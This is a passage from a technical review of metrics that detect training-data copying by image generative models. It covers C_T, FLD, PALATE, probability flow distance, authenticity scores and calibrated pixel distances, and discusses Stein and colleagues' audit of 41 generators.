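In Meehan and colleagues' own test of BigGAN on photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, C_T was well below zero unless they let the model use almost the full range of its random inputs. Restricting the inputs may have affected this result, because it makes the images more typical, which would lower C_T even if the model had memorised nothing. They also had only 50 held-out photographs per class, enough for just three regions.

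### Copies that average out

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, point out that even blatant copying can escape the Z score. Two of them had helped to design it. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are copies that always lie closer to the training set than a held-out image does. The other 60% are poor images that lie farther away five times out of six. Then

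Δ = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5

and the expected Z is 0. Dividing the space into regions helps only if the copies and the poor images fall into different regions.

Their alternative definition looks at each training image separately. Take a ball B around a training image x, and let p(B) and q(B) be the probabilities that a real image and a generated image fall inside it. A generated image in the ball counts as a copy of x if

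q(B) ≥ λp(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

The first condition means the model produces images this close to x at least λ times as often as it should. With λ = 20, a ball that should contain one image in 10,000 would have to contain at least one in 500 of the generated images. The second condition keeps the ball small, so that producing too many spaniels doesn't count as copying one photograph of a spaniel. The copy rate is the share of all generated images that count as copies of some training image. It is 1 for the copying baseline and 0 for a perfect model, and poor images elsewhere cannot cancel out the copies.

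Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the two moons dataset. Their generator copied 20 of its 2,000 training points, with a little noise, and drew its other outputs from a smeared version of the moons. For the older test, they used the score of the most suspicious region instead of the average across regions. The table shows when each test found statistically significant copying.

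| Share of outputs that are copies | New detector | Z score, 1 region | Z score, 5 or 10 regions | Z score, 20 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a perfect model) | no | no | no | no |
| 10% | yes | no | no | no |
| 20% | yes | no | no | no |
| 30% | yes | no | no | yes |
| 40% | yes | no | yes | yes |

The new detector needs only the training set and the model's outputs, with no held-out images. It has to estimate p(B) for balls so small that they may contain no training image except x itself. So it counts the training images in a larger ball and scales the result down, on the assumption that the share of images in a ball of radius r is proportional to rᵏ, where k is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. If k is 2 and a ball of radius 1 contains 1% of the training images, the estimate for a ball of radius 0.1 is 0.01%.

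That works well in two dimensions, but real images vary in many more ways and k is hard to estimate. If the estimate is too high by 2, the expected number of images in a ball a tenth as wide is 100 times too low. With λ = 20, the detector would then flag regions where the model had copied nothing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some smoothness assumption is necessary, because without one the number of training images needed has no upper limit. Their guarantee also requires a number of generated images that grows with the square of the training set's size. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion, before multiplying by further factors. They assume generated images are readily available because producing them takes only computation.

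Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the definition. A generator that applies a colour filter to its training images could have a copy rate of 0, because its pictures would be far from the originals in pixel space. Frequent duplicates could also hide copying. If a photograph appears 1,000 times in the training set, the detector's expected rate of similar images is 1,000 times as high, so a model that reproduces the photograph in that proportion doesn't count as copying.

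### Bell curves that shrink onto copies

C_T and the copy rate measure only copying, so a researcher still needs another score for fidelity and diversity. *Feature Likelihood Score* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) combines copying, fidelity and diversity in one number, now better known as the feature likelihood divergence (FLD). FLD returns to using held-out likelihood but needs only the model's images, not its probabilities.

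The calculation uses each of the three sets for a different purpose:

1. A program converts all the images into feature vectors, usually with DINOv2, and centres a bell curve on every generated image.
2. It adjusts the width of each curve separately, so that together the curves give the training images the highest possible likelihood.
3. It computes the likelihood that the finished curves give to the held-out images.

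The score is

FLD = −(100/d) × log p(held-out images) − C

where d is the number of features and C is a constant that sets an ideal generator's score to 0. Lower is better. Unrealistic images put the curves in the wrong places, and missing variety leaves some held-out images without a curve nearby. Both worsen the score.

Copying worsens the score through the second step, in which the program sets the width of the curve around each generated image to make the training images more likely. If a generated image lies almost on top of a training image, the program can greatly raise that training image's likelihood by making the curve very narrow. Jiralerspong and colleagues prove that, for a close enough copy at distance δ from its original, the best width is about δ/√d, where d is the number of features. With a single feature, a copy at a distance of 0.01 gets a curve of width 0.01. A held-out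 image 0.5 away is then 50 widths from the centre and gets a density of practically zero, with a logarithm of about −1,246, so the copy's curve does not help predict unseen images. If the generated image were new and its curve had a width of 0.5, the same held-out image would be one width away and get a density of 0.48.

If only some of the generated images are copies, the curves for the others still cover the held-out images, so the penalty is modest. Jiralerspong and colleagues varied fidelity, diversity and copying in CIFAR-10 images and found that copying affected the score least, unless every image was a copy. They argue that this order is reasonable because a model that sometimes copies can still be useful if it also makes new images. But it means a model that copies a good deal could still score better than one that doesn't copy but makes slightly worse images.

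To detect copying, FLD's developers recommend taking the FLD computed on training images minus the FLD computed on held-out images, which is negative if the model fits its training images better. They tested this by gradually replacing images from a strong diffusion model with copies of training images, applying the same alteration, such as blurring or cropping, to the generated images and the copies. Of the measures they tried, only this difference consistently detected the copies under every alteration, though the effect was weaker when the alteration was large. C_T missed the copies under the largest alterations, and under the others it detected them only when they made up a substantial share of the images. Both measures did much worse in Stein and colleagues' audit of real generators than on these artificial mixtures.

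FLD relies on straight-line distance between feature vectors to reflect how similar two images look. It also relies on the feature network to represent training and held-out images in the same way, which it may not do if it was trained on those training images. With Inception-v3 features, four of the six ImageNet models that Jiralerspong and colleagues tested scored below 0, nominally better than an ideal generator. They suspect this happened because Inception-v3 was trained on the same ImageNet photographs and responds to them differently. That would distort any measure that compares generated images with both training and held-out images, including C_T.

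### A ratio of two distances

FLD is slow with large collections, and in one test it ran out of memory at 30,000 images. Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025), in *PALATE*, proposed a faster alternative that returns to comparing whole sets. They compute the same distance as CMMD, but with DINOv2 features, from the generated images to the held-out images (D_test) and to the training images (D_train). With sets of equal size, the score is

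PALATE = D_test / (D_test + D_train)

The score is ½ when the generated images are equally far from both sets, and 1 when they are exact copies of the training images in the comparison, because D_train is then 0.

Dziarmaga and colleagues tested 12 generators on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All scored between 0.499 and 0.506, and the researchers list this narrow range as the method's main limitation. The scores are close to ½ because, as with FID, a model's images are nearly as far from the training images as from the held-out ones. The formula also compares each image with itself, which adds the same amount to both distances and pulls the score further towards ½.

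A combined score averages PALATE with a rescaled version of D_test so that it also reflects image quality. It ranks seven CIFAR-10 models in the same order as human judges who tried to tell generated images from real ones. But PALATE accounts for only about 1% of the spread in the combined scores, so the agreement comes from the D_test term, which does not use the training set.

The choice of training images also affects the score. Dziarmaga and colleagues normally used 10,000 images from each set. If the training images are a random fifth of CIFAR-10's 50,000, a generator that copies from the full set will mostly produce copies whose originals are missing from the comparison. Its expected score is about 0.55 instead of 1. That is still higher than any of the real models scored, but a generator that alters its copies could easily score within their range. The similarity of two images at feature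 distance r is exp(−r²/200), so a copy 30 units from its original has a similarity of only 0.011 and counts as almost unrelated. A generator that altered every copy this much would score about 0.503, even if all the originals were in the comparison.

### The same noise through two models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, avoid the need for a held-out set by working with a true distribution that is known. Their measure applies to diffusion models. These usually add some randomness while they remove noise, but they can also run without it, following an equation called the probability flow. Each starting noise then leads to exactly one image, and the distribution alone determines which one. The probability flow distance (PFD) between distributions p and q is

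PFD(p, q) = √( average over noises z of ‖ψ(Φp(z)) − ψ(Φq(z))‖² )

where Φp(z) is the image that p's flow produces from noise z, and ψ is a feature network, SSCD in the main experiments. If two models turn the same noises into the same images, the distance is 0.

Let p be a standard normal distribution over a single feature, with the starting noise scaled so that p's flow returns each number z unchanged. If a generator's distribution is p shifted by 0.1, its flow maps z to z + 0.1, and its PFD from p is 0.1. The flow of the generator that outputs only −1 and +1 maps every negative z to −1 and every positive z to +1, so its PFD is about 0.64, although its FID is 0.

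A generator that has stored a long list of numbers would still do well here, because some stored number is always close to z. Images vary in far more ways, so the nearest stored image is usually visibly different. The copying baseline therefore has a large PFD from the true distribution.

Nobody knows the flow of the true distribution for ordinary photographs, so Zhang and colleagues trained one diffusion model, the teacher, on CIFAR-10 and treated its output as the true distribution. They then trained other models, the students, on between 64 and 65,536 of the teacher's images and gave teacher and students the same 10,000 noise samples. Students trained on few images copied them, while those trained on many produced new ones. PFD fell as the training sets grew, but the training and held-out losses, FID, and the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features did not consistently track the change from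 copying to producing new images.

The paper also shows that, with more than about 1,000 training images, the students' pictures increasingly resemble the teacher's pictures generated from the same noise. These pictures make the result easy to see, but they don't independently confirm it, because PFD measures that same resemblance.

PFD also tracked the start of copying within a single training run. With 4,096 training images, it reached its lowest point early and then rose as the student began to copy. With 65,536 images, PFD fell, rose and fell again while both losses fell steadily. A temporary rise in PFD is therefore not enough to show that copying has begun.

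Zhang and colleagues prove that PFD is 0 only for identical distributions, but the proof assumes that images are compared directly. If they are compared through a feature network, two different images could count as the same. The proof that a limited number of noise samples is enough also assumes that the flow changes smoothly, and this assumption fails for a model that has stored isolated images.

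PFD can also raise a false alarm if a generator produces the right images from the wrong noises. In the single-feature example, a generator that returns −z instead of z has exactly the right distribution, but the formula gives it a distance of 2. PFD is therefore unsuitable for GANs, which aren't trained to match a diffusion model's pairing of noises and images. It can miss copying too. If the teacher has memorised some CIFAR-10 photographs, a student that learned to reproduce them would match the teacher and get a good score.

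When the target is unknown, a researcher could train two diffusion models on separate halves of a collection and compute the PFD between them. Favero and colleagues' two face models became less alike once they began copying, so a growing distance would be a warning sign. The comparison would require a second model and leave each with only half the data, and it would miss any error that both made, such as producing only bland, typical faces.

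## An audit of 41 generators: the copy detectors fail as well

Most tests of copy detectors use artificial data or only a few generators. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein and colleagues tried three detectors on real models as part of a much larger audit of 41 generators: 13 for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, nine for the FFHQ faces and eight for LSUN-Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. They generated 100,000 images with each model and computed 17 metrics. They also collected more than 207,000 answers from 1,036 people paid to judge whether images were real.

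### Why agreement with people does not help

Each participant judged 200 images, half from one generator and half from its training set. People who cannot tell the two apart are wrong 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets, people made more errors on images from diffusion models than on those from any other type of model, and on FFHQ the error rate was about the same as for GANs. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception-v3 agreed strongly with the human judgements.

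Stein and colleagues put much of the blame on the feature network. They mapped which parts of an image most affect the Fréchet distance. With Inception-v3, this was usually a single object that the network could classify, and in portraits it was typically not the face. DINOv2 is trained with two networks that receive different views of the same photograph, and one learns to predict the other's output. Its maps covered the main objects and the overall structure of the picture.

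The Fréchet distance matched human judgement much better when computed with DINOv2 features. On ImageNet, participants misjudged 15% of the images in the test of StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and 29% in the test of DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model. The DINOv2 distances for the two models were 215 and 79 respectively, where lower is better.

None of this helps to detect copying, because copies look real. The real images in the human test came from the training set, so if the copying baseline had supplied the generated images, participants would have had to guess, with an error rate of about 50%. The highest error rates for trained models were 44% on CIFAR-10, 39% on bedrooms, 33% on ImageNet and 30% on faces. A score that matched the participants' judgements perfectly would therefore rank the copying baseline first.

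The copying baseline also beats the generators by a wide margin on the DINOv2 distance, where lower is better. ImageNet's validation photographs scored 21 against its training photographs, and stored training photographs should do at least as well. The best of the 11 ImageNet models scored 79. With Inception-v3 features, however, many recent generators score better than real photographs.

### Many copies on CIFAR-10, few elsewhere

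Stein and colleagues also checked whether the models that did well under DINOv2 were copying. They searched all 4.1 million generated images for copies, using a calibrated pixel distance adapted from the one Carlini, Hayes and colleagues introduced in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

Calibration is necessary because plain images are close to many others. Carlini and colleagues show a generated picture only 0.06 from a training image, but about as close to many other training images that contain blue sky. No single cut-off on the raw distance separated copies from new images on CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues therefore divide the distance by a measure of how crowded that part of the training set is:

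calibrated distance = ‖g − t‖ / (average of ‖t − t′‖ over the k training images t′ nearest to t)

where g is the generated image and t is the training image nearest to it. Suppose a generated sky is 0.06 from t, and t is on average 0.07 from its neighbours. The calibrated distance is 0.86, which is unremarkable. If a generated car is also 0.06 from its nearest training image, but that image is on average 0.24 from its neighbours, the result is 0.25, which suggests a copy.

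Most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced some exact copies, and the more powerful models tended to copy more. On ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedroom, Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying by any model, though they found some looser reconstructions with the same content but different pixels. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images were close reconstructions. They gave no exact total because some matches looked like errors. In some of these, the generated image was no closer to its match than other training photographs were.

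This result is the best argument for continuing to use FID, or preferably its DINOv2 version, on large datasets. If the leading ImageNet models produce almost no copies, copying cannot explain their ranking, so it matters little that the score cannot detect it. The result also fits the evidence that larger training sets delay memorisation.

But the search could not have found every kind of copying. A pixel distance can miss a shifted or recoloured copy, and Stein and colleagues say they did not design the study to detect collages of parts from different training images. The search could also have missed rare copies, since even a flawless search that finds none in 100,000 images is consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. Each model had trained on only one of the four datasets, so the result doesn't extend to systems like Stable Diffusion, which do copy heavily duplicated photographs.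 The evidence against copying in these models came from the search, not FID, so a new model would need its own search.

### The authenticity score

The audit included three detectors. The first, C_T, compares distances to the training set. The second, based on feature likelihood divergence (FLD), is the share of generated images that fit the training images better than the held-out ones. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) proposed the third, the authenticity score, as a separate measure of novelty, alongside new versions of precision and recall.

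Alaa and colleagues imagine that a generator flips a biased coin for every output. With probability A it makes something new, and otherwise it takes a training example and adds a little noise. To estimate A, a program finds the training image t nearest to each generated image g, then the training image t′ nearest to t. It labels g a copy if

‖g − t‖ ≤ ‖t − t′‖

The authenticity score is the share of generated images that escape this label.

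Suppose the training set is the numbers 0, 1 and 5. A generated 0.9 correctly counts as a copy of 1. But a generated 3.2 counts as a copy of 5, because it is 1.8 away from 5, while the training number nearest to 5 is 4 away from it. A generated −3 counts as authentic, even though it is far outside the data. Isolated training images therefore cause false alarms, and bad generated images can improve the score.

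The score did expose one case of copying. In a 2020 contest, 16 entries generated artificial intensive-care records, and the organisers ranked them by how useful the records were for training predictive models. The winning program added random noise to real patients' records. When Alaa and colleagues rescored the entries, the winning program was among the least authentic.

Their derivation assumes that, with a large training set, a new example almost never gets the copy label. This is wrong even for a single feature. Let the training values near a generated value lie at random, one unit apart on average. The distance r to the nearest one has density 2e^(−2r), and the chance that no other training value lies within r of that neighbour is e^(−r). A perfect generator's share of supposed copies is then

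∫ 2e^(−2r) e^(−r) dr = 2/3

Its authenticity is only about 33%, however large the training set. Stein and colleagues measured 41% for a perfect generator in two dimensions. Alaa and colleagues take an authenticity of 0.4 for a generator of patient records to mean that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed. The score alone cannot support that conclusion, because a generator that has copied no patient's record can score about the same.

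### From a controlled test to real models

Stein and colleagues first tested the detectors on images with a known degree of copying. They used a variational autoencoder for faces that builds each image from 62 layers of codes. The face is new if all the codes are random, but it resembles a training photograph if the first few layers use that photograph's codes. With 41 such layers, the face is an almost exact reproduction.

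All three detectors' scores moved in the right direction. Authenticity fell from nearly 100% to 20%, and C_T went from positive to strongly negative, which indicates copying. FLD rose only slightly, too little to reflect how blatant the copying had become. In this test, every image in a batch was copied to the same degree, and nothing else about the generator changed.

The detectors did much worse on the 13 CIFAR-10 generators. C_T was above 43 for all of them, which indicates no copying, although the pixel search had found copies from most. Authenticity ranged from 77% to 94%. ResFlow, one of the weaker models, scored lowest, although the search had found it less prone to copying. Real test photographs, which the models had not seen, scored 72%, below the output of all 13 models.

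Stein and colleagues tested authenticity and C_T by replacing the training images in the calculation with held-out CIFAR-10 images, which the models had never seen and so could not have memorised. A score that responds to memorisation should then show much less copying. Both scores stayed close to their original values, which showed that they were mostly measuring something other than memorisation. The researchers could not run this test on the FLD measure, but it did not track the amount of copying either.

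The swap test has two weaknesses. CIFAR-10's training and test sets share some near-duplicates, so a copy of a training image can also be close to a test image. More importantly, copies may have been too rare to affect an average. If 0.5% of a model's images are copies, they can lower its authenticity by at most half a point, while the models differ by up to 17 points for other reasons. The test therefore shows that these scores miss the amounts of copying that real models produce, but it doesn't show that they would miss a model that mostly copies.

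An experiment with points in a plane helps to explain what the scores respond to. The true distribution was a mixture of five bell curves, and Stein and colleagues scored several artificial generators:

| Generator | Authenticity | C_T | FLD measure | Modified C_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 41% | −0.23 | 60% | 0.05 |
| Only the five centres | 20% | −16.14 | 60% | −0.86 |
| Copies of training points | 0% | −25.26 | 90% | −16.71 |
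| Curves 4.5 times too wide | 77% | 18.42 | 55% | 1.37 |

C_T scores the generator that outputs only the five centres almost like a copier, because typical points are close to many training points. Authenticity is highest for the generator that matches the data worst. Stein and colleagues conclude that C_T mainly detects a lack of variety and that authenticity mainly reflects fidelity.

The same confusion probably affected DiT-XL-2, one of the ImageNet models. Its C_T was 34 with normal settings and −43 when the same network used strong guidance, which makes images more typical of their class. Guidance reduced the effective number of different images per class from 14.2 to 5.6. This loss of variety could explain the change in C_T without any copying, though guidance might also have made some copies more likely.

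The modified C_T in the table reverses the measurement by comparing how far training and held-out images are from their nearest generated image. A generator that produces only typical images therefore affects both distances alike. This change removed the false alarm in the plane. On the CIFAR-10 models, the modified C_T did better than the original but still did not track the number of copies well.

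### Counting copies

Because none of the detectors was reliable, Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with the calibrated pixel distance and reporting the share of copied images beside the DINOv2 scores. This takes considerable work, because someone has to choose the number of neighbours k and the cut-off for each dataset, then check the matches by eye. They used 50 neighbours for three of the datasets but only three, all from the same class, for ImageNet. They warn that no single setting works for every model and dataset, and that the resulting share should not be used to rank models.

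Calibration doesn't remove all false matches. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applied Carlini and colleagues' version of calibration to 5,000 images from a CIFAR-10 model. The ten strongest matches were mostly blurry pictures in nearly a single colour, and none was a copy.

Many recent papers on memorisation report FID beside a simpler measure, the distance ratio that Bonnaire and colleagues used. With t₁ and t₂ as the nearest and second-nearest training images, a generated image g counts as a copy if

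‖g − t₁‖ / ‖g − t₂‖ < 1/3

Sterling and colleagues also use this ratio, as do Jaziri and colleagues. It needs no hand-tuning and gives a percentage to plot throughout training. Sterling and colleagues apply it to 1,024 images at a time, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points when half the images are copies.

Counting copies makes FID much easier to interpret. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, FID improved while the models copied and again once they made new images. The share of copies distinguishes the two cases, since it is close to 100% for the smallest training sets and zero for the largest.

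*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) points out that the ratio does not require an exact match. The result also depends partly on an unrelated photograph. If a generated face is 0.10 from its nearest training image and 0.32 from the second nearest, the ratio is 0.31 and the face counts as a copy. If the training set also contained a photograph 0.28 from the face, the ratio would be 0.36 and the same face would no longer count.

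Duplicates cause a worse problem. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, a near-copy is equally far from both instances, so the ratio is 1 and the test misses the copy. Yet models are especially likely to copy duplicated photographs. The calibrated distance is less vulnerable because one duplicate among 50 neighbours barely changes the average.

The ratio failed to separate the four models in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), perhaps partly because CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates. A two-stage filter that also used image features did find differences, identifying between 426 and 530 copied pairs per model in batches of 100,000 images, or about 0.5%.

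Some other published figures are not comparable with these counts. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) cites Carlini and colleagues' total of 1,280 memorised CIFAR-10 images, found by generating about a million images with 16 models. That total is a count of training images, about 2.6% of the set, whereas the distance ratio gives a share of generated images. A model that constantly repeats one training photograph has a high share of copied outputs but exposes only one training image.

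### How the threshold changes the answer

SSCD, the network trained to recognise copies, can match images that differ in their pixels, but researchers disagree about how similar two images must be to count as copies. Somepalli and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, Marion and Wu 0.6, and Zhao and colleagues 0.7. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues, 2025) used 0.85 for microscope images of embryos. A higher threshold is plausible there because embryos look so alike, but it also lets more altered copies through.

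Narahari and colleagues were careful in other ways. They computed FID against 1,000 held-out images, warned that copying can improve the score, and chose their models using both FID and SSCD. However, they checked only 50 generated images per setting. Even if none of the 50 was a copy, the true share of copies could be as high as about 6%.

Kriplani and colleagues recommend SSCD only for images like those it was trained on, and advise reporting several thresholds. They also criticise reporting only the 95th percentile of the similarities. If 4% of a model's images are copies and a new method removes all of them, that percentile may not change.

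SolidMark tests for memorisation without comparing pictures. It adds a grey border of a random shade to every image before training, then gives the trained model one of those images without its border and has it fill the border in. The shade is unrelated to the picture, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have stored something about that particular image. The method works only for models trained with the borders, and it doesn't measure how often a model outputs copies.

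SolidMark also needs a threshold for how close a shade must be to count as a match. In a test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 5,000 images, Kriplani and colleagues counted 1,085 memorised images at a tolerance of 0.1, 557 at 0.05 and 68 at 0.005. If they queried every image and the shades were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing would produce up to about 1,000, 500 and 50 matches, so most of the matches they counted may have been luck. This could also explain why methods that lowered SSCD similarity barely changed SolidMark's counts, though the researchers attribute this to the difference between copying content and copying pixels.

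The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024), researchers searched 50,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 generators for copies. SSCD and the calibrated pixel distance picked out very different images, so the researchers combined the strongest matches from both and labelled about 500 or 600 per model by hand. In *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching*, She, Su and Wang (2026) report FID together with a nearest-neighbour test that found their generated images no closer to the training data than expected. This is limited evidence against memorisation because the test used Inception-v3 features, which are not designed to recognise copies.

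Thresholds matter less for comparisons within one experiment. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that memorisation has no single operational definition, but finds similar overall patterns when it varies the thresholds. A claim that one model starts copying before another can therefore be sound even if the exact percentage of copies is unreliable.

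Stein and colleagues' swap could also help choose a threshold. A researcher could count matches against the training images, then against an equal number of held-out images from the same source. Plain skies and other false matches should be about equally common in both counts, while real copies should appear almost only in the first. If a threshold gives 500 matches with the training set and 480 with the held-out set, most of them are images that merely look alike. With counts of 500 and 10, nearly all the training-set matches are probably copies.
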